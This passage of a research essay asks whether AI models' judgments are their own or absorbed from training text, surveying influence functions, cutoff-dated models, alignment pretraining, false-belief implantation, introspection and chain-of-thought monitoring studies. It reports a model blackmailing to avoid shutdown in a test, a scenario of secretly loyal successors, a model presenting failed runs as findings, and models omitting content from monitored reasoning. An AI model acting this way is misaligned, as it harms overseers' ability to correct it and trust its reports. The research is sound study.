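It may seem odd that a system trained to predict human writing could contradict the people who wrote it. Part of the explanation is probably post-training on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program compares the result with a known answer, runs the code or checks the proof. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the best possible result under that penalty is

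new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model gives a popular but wrong answer 90 percent of the time and the correct one 10 percent of the time. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong one receives 0, and β is 0.25, the formula multiplies the correct answer's weight by e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability from 10 to about 86 percent. If the reward came instead from raters who shared the popular belief, the same formula would raise the wrong answer's probability to 99.8 percent.

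Under the formula, an answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero, so the model has to find the correct answer occasionally before training can reinforce it. An answer key can also pass on its author's mistakes. Training a model on the original solutions to the TheoPhysEval problems would have rewarded it for repeating the experts' errors. A proof checker avoids this problem and can reward a proof of something that nobody knew before.

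The model still has to find the proof itself. A model that couldn't go back to correct a bad step would complete a 200-step proof about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts if it chose a good step half the time, and about once in seven if it chose one 99 percent of the time. Real models can backtrack, so this exaggerates the difficulty, but blind guessing followed by checking would still never produce a 111-page argument like the one about ω. The model needs to judge which steps are promising long before the checker can confirm anything.

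Neither the matrix proofs nor TheoPhysEval included a comparison of a model before and after this kind of training, so they don't show how much of the success is due to the training. They also don't show whether it improves a model's judgment of stories, moral arguments or research plans, which no program can check.

### Research work without an answer key

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded the results against its standards for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment.

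*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered six models, including two newer ones, and found that none reached the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

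One would expect a model with secondhand views to reuse existing ideas. The other failures look more like poor judgment than repetition. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave other models too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra reached this wrong conclusion by itself, since no one had published it.

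Epoch's standard is also partly a matter of taste. If its staff prefer a plain chart to a crowded one, a low score shows that the model doesn't share their preference. Most people would probably agree with the staff about that chart, but they may agree less about which research question to choose.

Chandra and colleagues noticed something similar in physics. In their experience, agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems, and when asked for new ones they focus on details that people find uninteresting. The team could not quantify this. It is a little surprising if models get their taste from what people write, because they are trained on many papers about questions that physicists thought worth asking. One possible reason is that physicists rarely write about the questions they considered and dropped, so the training text contains many examples of good choices and few of bad ones.

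### New arguments in philosophy

Philosophy would be a good place to look for a model's own judgment where there is no set procedure for checking answers, since nobody has yet published a response to a new argument that the model could repeat. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. There is little evidence so far, and much of it concerns what philosophers think of the models.

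*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymized answers to philosophical questions and gave interviews about AI. As the philosophers came to recognize the models' formal competence, they drew sharper limits around what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking. They may have learned what the models' answers were missing, or they may have raised their standards because the models had met the old ones. A study of philosophers' attitudes can't easily tell which happened, and it doesn't test whether a model can tell a good new argument from a bad one.

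A proof checker can do part of the work of testing a new verdict. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system for philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) presents it as a working prototype. Pensatura puts arguments into formal terms and uses the proof checker Lean to check them. But Lean can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Take the argument that only beings that feel pain matter morally, that plants feel no pain, and that plants therefore don't matter morally. The conclusion follows, but people who reject it will mostly dispute the first premise, which Lean can't assess.

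### Does the skill transfer?

One view is that models learn general skills by solving checkable problems. A model that finds long proofs has to notice gaps in an argument and give up on approaches that aren't working, and those skills should also help with an essay or a safety plan. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research, though he says journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

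The opposing view is that a model learns what is interesting, beautiful or important from human writing and ratings, and nothing later corrects what it learned. A false lemma eventually makes a proof fail, but a model that chooses a dull research question can still answer it correctly and earn the full reward. Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but no later event settles whether a novel was good.

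Epoch's results partly support both sides. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude improved from 65 to 82 percent within weeks, so poor judgment on open-ended work is not a fixed limit. But the newer GPT model scored the same 65 percent as its predecessor, 17 points below a Claude model with similar benchmark scores, so benchmark skill evidently isn't enough by itself. The comparison can't settle the matter, because these models differ in many ways besides their training on checkable problems.

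I suspect that a model's ability to find flaws transfers better than its sense of what matters, because mathematics gives constant practice at finding flaws. When GPT-4o reviewed finance papers, its scores for correctness predicted publication but its scores for significance did not, which may reflect the same difference.

A developer could test this by saving copies of a model at several points during its training on mathematics and code. Each copy would judge the same unpublished essays, in strong and weak versions, under famous and unknown names. If the skill transfers to judging essays, later copies should respond more to an essay's quality and less to the author's name. For philosophy, the developer could write new arguments with and without a planted logical error, some for popular conclusions and some for unpopular ones. Philosophers who disagree about the conclusion could still agree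 on where the error is, and a model that found errors only in arguments for unpopular conclusions would be relying on popular opinion.

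## Can a verdict be traced to the text the model was trained on?

A label swap changes how a work is described in the prompt, but not what the model learned about that work in training. Someone with access to the training text can look for the documents that influenced a verdict, or train another model on different text and compare the two verdicts. The second method comes closest to the definition used here because it changes the discourse the model learns from. Training another model is expensive, however, and most developers don't publish their training text.

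### Which documents influenced the answer?

An *influence function* estimates how an answer would have differed if the developer had left out one training document, without the expense of training the model again. Let a list how quickly the answer's log probability rises as each of the model's weights increases, and let d do the same for the document. Then

influence = aᵀ H⁻¹ d,

where H describes how the training loss curves around the finished weights. The result is large and positive if the same adjustments to the weights make both the document and the answer more probable. Dividing it by the number of training documents gives the approximate drop in the answer's log probability without that document.

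For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the most influential passages were about survival or about machines with humanlike feelings. Larger models can evidently draw on text that shares an idea with the reply but not its wording, which makes a borrowed opinion harder to recognize.

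Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared factual recall with reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For the factual questions, the top documents often contained the answer, and different facts depended on different documents. For the mathematical questions, the answer rarely appeared in the top documents. A document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, even with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code.

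The same contrast would be useful for verdicts. If the documents that most influence a model's opinion of a story are reviews of that story, the opinion is probably secondhand. If the same essays on plot and dialogue influence its opinions of many stories, the model has more likely learned a way of judging.

Influence functions are much less useful when an opinion is spread thinly over many documents. In an invented example, a model gives the word "excellent" a probability of 0.60, and 10,000 reviews of the same book each add 0.0001 to its log probability. Leaving any one review out of training would keep the probability at almost exactly 0.60. Leaving them all out would lower it to about 0.22 if their effects added up. A list of the most influential documents might include none of these reviews, although together they produced the verdict. Adding up the estimates is also risky, because the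 formula assumes a small change to the weights, and leaving out all 10,000 reviews may change them by more than that.

### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace*, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a simpler method: it searches the training text for long, distinctive stretches of a model's answer that occur there word for word, and shows the matching documents within seconds. It works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the several trillion tokens they were trained on, so nobody has to guess whether a text was included. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and the search misses opinions that the model has paraphrased.

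Exact matching therefore works best for fixed phrases. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used it to find out where chatbots get the sentence that they are only language models without feelings. She counted phrases in two pretraining collections, the Pile and the newer Dolma, and in two collections used for OLMo 2's post-training. These are the occurrences per billion tokens:

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
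|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst also tracked a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through its training. She gave it the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and recorded the probability of the next word. At the end of pretraining, "access" had a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" only 0.0013. After training on about 0.65 billion tokens of the example dialogues, the probability of "feelings" had risen to 0.25. She had expected the model to learn to deny having feelings from the chatbot transcripts in its pretraining text, but four trillion tokens of pretraining barely changed the probability of "feelings".

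This is better evidence than a match alone, because the probability jumped at the stage where the phrase became common. It also shows that the developers' choices mattered more here than what people wrote online. Šekrst adds that explaining where the wording came from doesn't prove that nothing else affects the answer, since people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings.

### Models trained only on old text

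If a model's training text ends in 1913, the model can't be repeating an opinion that nobody expressed until 1950. Many of the first models with a fixed cutoff date came from finance, where researchers wanted forecasts free of hindsight. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Ranke-4B has earlier cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946. Gao and colleagues mention a newer model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of dated text, but note that this kind of training is expensive and ties researchers to one model design.

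Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. A scan of an 1890 novel may include a modern preface, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 "includes some post-1900 data", so its developer also trained a cleaner one.

Post-training can introduce modern knowledge and attitudes into a model trained on old text, since developers often use a modern model to write the example conversations. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) restricted the answers in their examples to vocabulary from historical source documents. This excludes words like "penicillin" but not necessarily modern attitudes, which a writer can express in the words of 1913.

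Researchers look for leaks by measuring a model's *surprisal*, −log p, on descriptions of dated events. Surprisal should rise for events after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, says this rise should be compared with a control model's, since later text may be harder for any model to predict. Luo's team also built a benchmark of 2,344 events to check whether their model knew enough about the period before the cutoff and nothing about the period after. These tests detect leaked events better than leaked opinions.

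The most interesting use of such a model would be to see whether it reaches a later view by itself. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* raises this question about Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. But Einstein had published both special and general relativity by 1916, and text from the 1920s discusses them widely.

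GPT-1900 has a more suitable date. For the version *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer presented evidence that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about why the old theory fails. This gave the model a lot of help toward the later view, because someone who knew twentieth-century physics chose the observations and designed the rewards. This version also seems to start from the base model that was trained on the leaked text.

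No dated model seems to have passed this test without help so far, but failing it is weak evidence that a model only repeats opinion. If a model trained on text up to 1913 defends colonial rule, it may be repeating the majority opinion of the time, or it may be too weak to follow an argument. Such weakness could come from too little training text. Luo's model has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens, while the much smaller OLMo 2 model that Šekrst studied learned from about 74 times as many.

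A verdict against colonial rule would be ambiguous as well, because many people opposed colonial rule before 1913 and the model could be repeating them. A tester could instead describe an invented territory, and vary whether its inhabitants had agreed to foreign rule and whether they could end it. A model that was only repeating the critics would condemn every version.

### Changing what a model learns about AI

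Developers can also keep the date range of the training text the same and change which topics it covers. Web text contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model trained on it may come to expect an AI assistant to act that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text.

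The team trained one model on ordinary text. For a second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI, roughly 9 percent of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, which showed AI systems making bad choices in high-stakes situations for one model and good choices for the other. The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals.

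The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model picked the bad option. The invented documents described situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but the team wrote none for the second set.

| Training text | Matching documents written | No matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Without documents about AI | 31 | 22 |
| With added bad examples | 51 | 40 |
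| With added good examples | 9 | 6 |

The questions stayed the same, but the text the model had absorbed changed, and its answers changed with it. The good examples worked nearly as well on scenarios that no document resembled, so the model hadn't just memorized which option to pick. The bad examples had a small effect on scenarios that resembled the documents and none on the others. Even 51 percent is about what chance would give.

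The filtered model is harder to interpret because the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as alarming stories, so we can't tell from the lower figures which of these mattered. The questions are also about what an AI assistant would do, and a model without post-training can treat that as a request for a prediction. Descriptions of AI are reasonable evidence for such a prediction, but much worse evidence about which option is right.

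The effect survived post-training. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples picked the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained with ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained with bad examples also did better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, models don't simply copy what they learn about AI.

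Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost around $40,000, which a university could afford. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain the model from scratch.

### What developers write for their models

In a test with a fictional dilemma, Claude Opus 4 sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment by Tice's team makes this explanation plausible, but confirming it would require training a model of Claude's size without that text.

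Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would correct the behavior in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to give users good advice about ethical dilemmas they faced worked better, and cut the model's misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

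Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondhand summary, gives further figures. Training on responses that included ethical deliberation lowered the rate on a blackmail test from 22 to 3 percent, while the same responses without the deliberation lowered it only to 15 percent. About 3 million tokens of the advice data matched the gains from 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test.

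These results are good evidence that text written by a developer can change how a model chooses between right and wrong, but they don't show that all of the resulting choices just repeat that text. A model that refuses blackmail only in the familiar test has learned a verdict. The model trained on advice applied something it learned from other people's dilemmas to its own, as one would expect if it had learned a standard.

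The model might instead have become more cautious about everything. To check, the tester could make a counterfactual edit, adding a case in which the AI has to warn an engineer that it will report a safety violation, because the law requires the report. The warning resembles a threat, but a model that understood what is wrong with blackmail should distinguish the two.

### Implanting a belief

Another kind of experiment adds an invented belief to a finished model. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a false claim for granted. The experimenter then continues training the finished model on these texts, as in pretraining, and asks it about the claim.

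*Believe It or Not* (2025) measured how deeply such beliefs took hold by testing whether a model used the false claim in related questions, such as estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged or told to scrutinize it. Models trained on invented documents often passed these tests, while models given the claim in the prompt or through direct edits to their weights did not. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were much more fragile.

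Before it was trained on the documents, the Llama model in the study also rated many of them as very likely to be machine-written. On most subjects, these ratings were often nearly as high as its ratings for documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. Training still led it to adopt the claims, and afterwards it rated the documents as more realistic. Training has no step for rejecting a document the model suspects is fake, since it makes the next word more probable whether or not the model would rate the source as trustworthy.

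*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared the usual method, which used 10,000 documents for each of 25 claims, with one that needs fewer resources and trains a model to accept whatever claims the prompt states. The second method worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs gave way when a user kept pushing back, while beliefs trained in by the usual method held up better.

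A model's firmness under questioning is poor evidence that it worked a claim out for itself, because it may have learned the claim from documents that somebody recently made up.

The same method could measure how much absorbed opinion affects a verdict. The tester would take an unpublished story and make two copies of a model, training one on thousands of invented rave reviews of the story and the other on equally detailed negative ones. Neither copy would train on the story. Both would then judge a strong and a weak version of it without its title. This repeats the earlier test that crossed content with label, but puts the story's reputation in the training text instead of the prompt.

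The number of reviews would have to vary, because 10,000 is far more than most books get. The reviews would also need enough detail for the model to recognize the story. If the model didn't connect the text with the reviews, a small difference between the copies would prove nothing.

### Consciousness without the talk about it

A model's statements about its own consciousness are the hardest case, because the tester can't edit the thing being judged and the training text is full of people describing their inner lives. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner anticipated this problem in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, where they proposed the AI Consciousness Test. The tester first asks whether a machine thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. Harder questions cover swapping bodies, life after death and the philosophy of consciousness. At the top level, the tester checks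 whether the machine invents such ideas without human input.

Schneider and Turner argue that people grasp these ideas easily because they know firsthand what experience is like, and that a machine without experience would find them very hard. The tester would keep the machine off the internet and away from information about consciousness and neuroscience so that it couldn't copy its answers. Passing would be sufficient evidence of consciousness, but failing wouldn't show that the machine lacks it, since a baby would fail too.

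Today's chatbots have been trained on text about consciousness. In Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, Schneider writes that their claims to be conscious are not evidence either way, and that a model has to be tested before it is trained on such text. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers also asked for a model trained without it, though he expected this to provide only somewhat stronger evidence.

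The small OLMo 2 model's answers support this caution. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with walks by the river and jogging in the park. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denials in 115 models and also found that the denials depended on the context of the conversation.

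Both sides of the public argument tend to apply this point only to the answers they dislike. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) objects that Anthropic's constitution, which calls Claude's consciousness "deeply uncertain", in effect trains Claude to think it may be conscious. If that is right, Claude's expressions of uncertainty are weak evidence about whether it is conscious. By the same reasoning, as Šekrst argues, a denial that a developer trained into a model is no evidence that the model lacks experience.

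Nobody seems to have published the full experiment. *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the computing would cost $3 million to $30 million for a model large enough to be informative. The proposers hope to train one with a trillion parameters. They cite the research group Anima Labs for the claim that interesting introspection requires at least 70 billion, though that figure may come from only one of the group's members. A commenter is already working on models of up to about 8 billion parameters and has found it quite difficult to build filters that catch everything.

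Filtering can be very effective for a technical subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical content from the training text of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and the method worked better on larger models. Talk of inner life would probably be harder to filter than medicine, which has its own vocabulary, because it appears in every novel in which a character wonders, remembers or lies.

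Several commenters on the proposal doubt that any filter can work, because a strict one may leave the model unable to understand the questions, while a loose one lets it piece together the idea of consciousness from what remains. One check is to filter a different concept, such as love, out of a second model's training text. If the second model recovers that concept as easily as the first recovers consciousness, the first result may only show that models are good at filling gaps.

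*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes the same difficulty for the original test. Even the question "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" requires the machine to know what survival is. The paper's main objection is an "audience problem". The test appeals to people who worry that a machine could talk convincingly about experience without the right internal structure. Those people should still worry after the machine passes, because some unconscious mechanism could explain its answers even if it never copied anyone. People without that worry would not have asked for such a strict test.

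Keeping human discourse out of training can therefore rule out repetition as an explanation, but it leaves other explanations open. The nearest completed experiment avoids human language almost entirely. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of simple agents on a cooperative task in which each agent could see only its own state and had to tell its partner about it. The agents began with no language, only seven meaningless tokens to send, and learned to use them mainly to report their own states.

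Each agent also received an echo of what it had sent, and learned to detect when the echo differed from the message it had meant to send. Wu and Xiao say that neither the task alone nor the agents' design alone would have led one to expect this. They don't claim that the agents experience anything. The agents developed a way of referring to themselves that they can't have copied from people, but the task rewarded them for reporting their states, so the result is little evidence of whether a system would start describing an inner life without such a reward.

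## Can the model's explanations or its internal workings show which it is doing?

Asking a model how it reached a verdict is much easier than training another model on different text. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who has a model's weights can examine its computation. Each of these could help identify a secondhand verdict, though each provides less direct evidence than it seems to.

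### Asking the model

People usually know they are hungry without watching how much they eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that differs from how others know them. *Introspection* here means access to one's own states that an outside observer lacks. Suppose a model says it probably relied on reviews because the novel is famous. This may be true, but anyone who knows the novel is famous could have guessed the same.

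*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a weaker definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. A model might meet this definition by using text it has just written to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for the stricter definition. In its temperature test, a different model that saw the same prompt and text estimated the temperature just as well. If that is always so, a tester could learn as much from another model as from a self-report.

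Experiments using the stricter definition have had mixed results. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own responses to hypothetical prompts better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, note that Binder's models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection. Song's team asked models without such training about language and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. This experiment is the closest to our question because calling a sentence grammatical is a simple judgment.

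*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports more favorable results. Frontier models showed privileged access to how they would respond on its benchmark, but this ability did not carry over in a simple way from one task or model to another.

Another kind of experiment changes the model's internal state and tests whether the model detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added that pattern while the model was processing something unrelated. The model was told this might happen and was asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. It sometimes reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

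*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's answers carried information about which concept had been injected, even when the injection was removed before the question and the model had to answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list of concepts. This ruled out the explanation that the injection only made the model more likely to write related words. The model may still detect only that something is irregular, a possibility that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also raises. Noticing an injection and naming it seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained to do both reached 95.5 percent for noticing and 71.2 percent for naming. Such training may create a detector that ordinary models lack.

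None of this would let a model reliably answer "Did you work this out or remember it?" An injected concept is present in the model's activity at the time of the question, but an opinion's origin lies in training, and the model may contain no record of the documents that shaped it. Without such a record, even perfect access to the model's current state could reveal the opinion but not its source.

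A model might at least be able to report that it recognizes the work, although Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize papers that appeared after its release. Testing whether a model knows when it is repeating an opinion requires cases where the tester knows the answer, and training a model on invented reviews, as described earlier, would provide some. The tester would ask the model whether anything it had read influenced its score, then give the same transcript to a second model and ask it to guess. If the first model were right 75 percent of the time and the second 74 percent, the self-report would have added almost nothing.

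### Reading the written reasoning

The text a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They often test this by planting a hint, such as a note that a professor favors option C. They ask each question with and without the hint, select the cases in which the answer switches to C, and calculate

admission rate = switches where the reasoning admits using the hint / all switches.

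If the hint changes 40 answers and its use is acknowledged in the reasoning for 12 of them, the rate is 30 percent. As with a label swap, a careful tester also corrects for ordinary variation between runs.

In Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such results to psychology experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes. The LLM judges that followed author labels without mentioning them fit the same pattern.

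Models that reason at length may explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only hints that appealed to sycophancy. Another study found that reasoning is also often unfaithful in natural settings, where no hint is planted. Newer tests include moral judgments. In one of the six evaluations in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the prompt encourages an incorrect moral judgment, and a second model has to detect this influence from the reasoning without seeing the final answer.

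A remembered reputation is harder to test for than a hint. The tester knows the exact hint and can search the reasoning for it, but doesn't know what the model learned about a novel in training. If the reasoning mentions a prize, the tester has good reason to suspect that the prize influenced the score, but reasoning that mentions only plot and dialogue is weak evidence that reputation played no part.

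Instructions can make the reasoning even less informative. The UK AI Security Institute found in tests that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Wang and Zhou told their model to ignore anything it already knew about a story. Such an instruction may keep the model from mentioning a story's reputation while the reputation still influences its judgment.

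A tester can learn more by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Lie to Me* describes a study that cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. If a model is judging a story, the tester could insert the false statement that the ending contradicts the plot and let the model continue. If the model accepts the statement but still gives the story 9 out of 10, its written criticism probably didn't determine the score.

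A verdict can also stay the same when the model writes no reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models sometimes solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. They may have remembered the answers or calculated them silently. To tell which, the study paraphrased problems without changing their meaning and also made counterfactual edits, after which silent calculation should still work but a remembered answer should not.

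Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to better pretraining. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only those that would take at most 6 minutes. A model that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning could probably form an opinion of a short story the same way.

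Developers may be able to counteract the trend. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less useful. But informative reasoning may still be misleading when a verdict is secondhand. If a model remembers that a novel is admired and then writes a page praising its plot, a reader can easily predict the high score from the page but can't tell where the score came from.

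### A direction for reasoning and recall

The remaining place to look is inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. A *direction* is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in that list. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that distinguishes working an answer out from recalling it. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters two sets of questions. Some required reasoning, such as arithmetic, and others required memory, such as the capital of a country. The direction is the difference between the average activations,

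r = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on memory questions,

measured just before the model starts to answer. The team then steered the models by replacing the activations h with h + αr. A positive α pushes the model toward its typical state on reasoning questions, and a negative α toward its typical state on memory questions.

Activations also tended to lie further along r for questions that needed more reasoning. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in one large collection needed, and for Llama 3 8B these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with position along r. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle. Steering toward reasoning raised Gemma 2's score on the reasoning questions in this collection from 29.2 to 44.7 percent, but Mistral's only from 20.8 to 21.7. On GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems,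 the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points.

A comparison with altered problems is more relevant to secondhand answers. When the team steered the models away from reasoning, their accuracy fell less on the original GSM-8k problems than on new versions with different numbers. Steering them only slightly improved their scores on the original problems a little. The models had probably seen some of these problems in training and could answer them from memory, which didn't help when the numbers changed.

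Another result from the study is less convincing. The team selected 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Steering raised accuracy on these questions from 0 to 21 percent. Since every original answer was wrong, any disturbance that changed the answers would have corrected some by luck. Steering in a random direction by the same amount would have been a useful control.

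In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested one very small model (0.6 billion parameters) on 400 questions and found two further problems. A single direction separated mathematics from trivia with 99.75 percent accuracy, but a simple classifier using only the words in the questions reached 96 percent, so the direction may partly reflect vocabulary. Hong and Zhou's team found a direction that separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in both English and Chinese, which partly addresses this concern. Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The two kinds of question remained just as easy to separate, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45. A tester would therefore have to find the direction again after each round of training.

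Even a reliable sign that a model had reasoned would not show that its judgment was its own. A model could reason that a novel deserves a 9 because it won a major prize and prize committees are usually careful. That verdict rests entirely on other people's opinions. By contrast, a model that rejects a drug trial for lacking a control group, like the student described earlier, takes its standard from memory, but its verdict depends on the trial.

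### Removing memorized text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, changed the weights instead of the activations. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for parts of the weights that the model uses for many texts and low for parts that matter only for reciting one passage, though the latter may have high curvature for that passage. The team removed the low-curvature parts from three of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

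The original model recited 99.9 percent of a set of memorized passages exactly, and the edited one 3.4 percent. For historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
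| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

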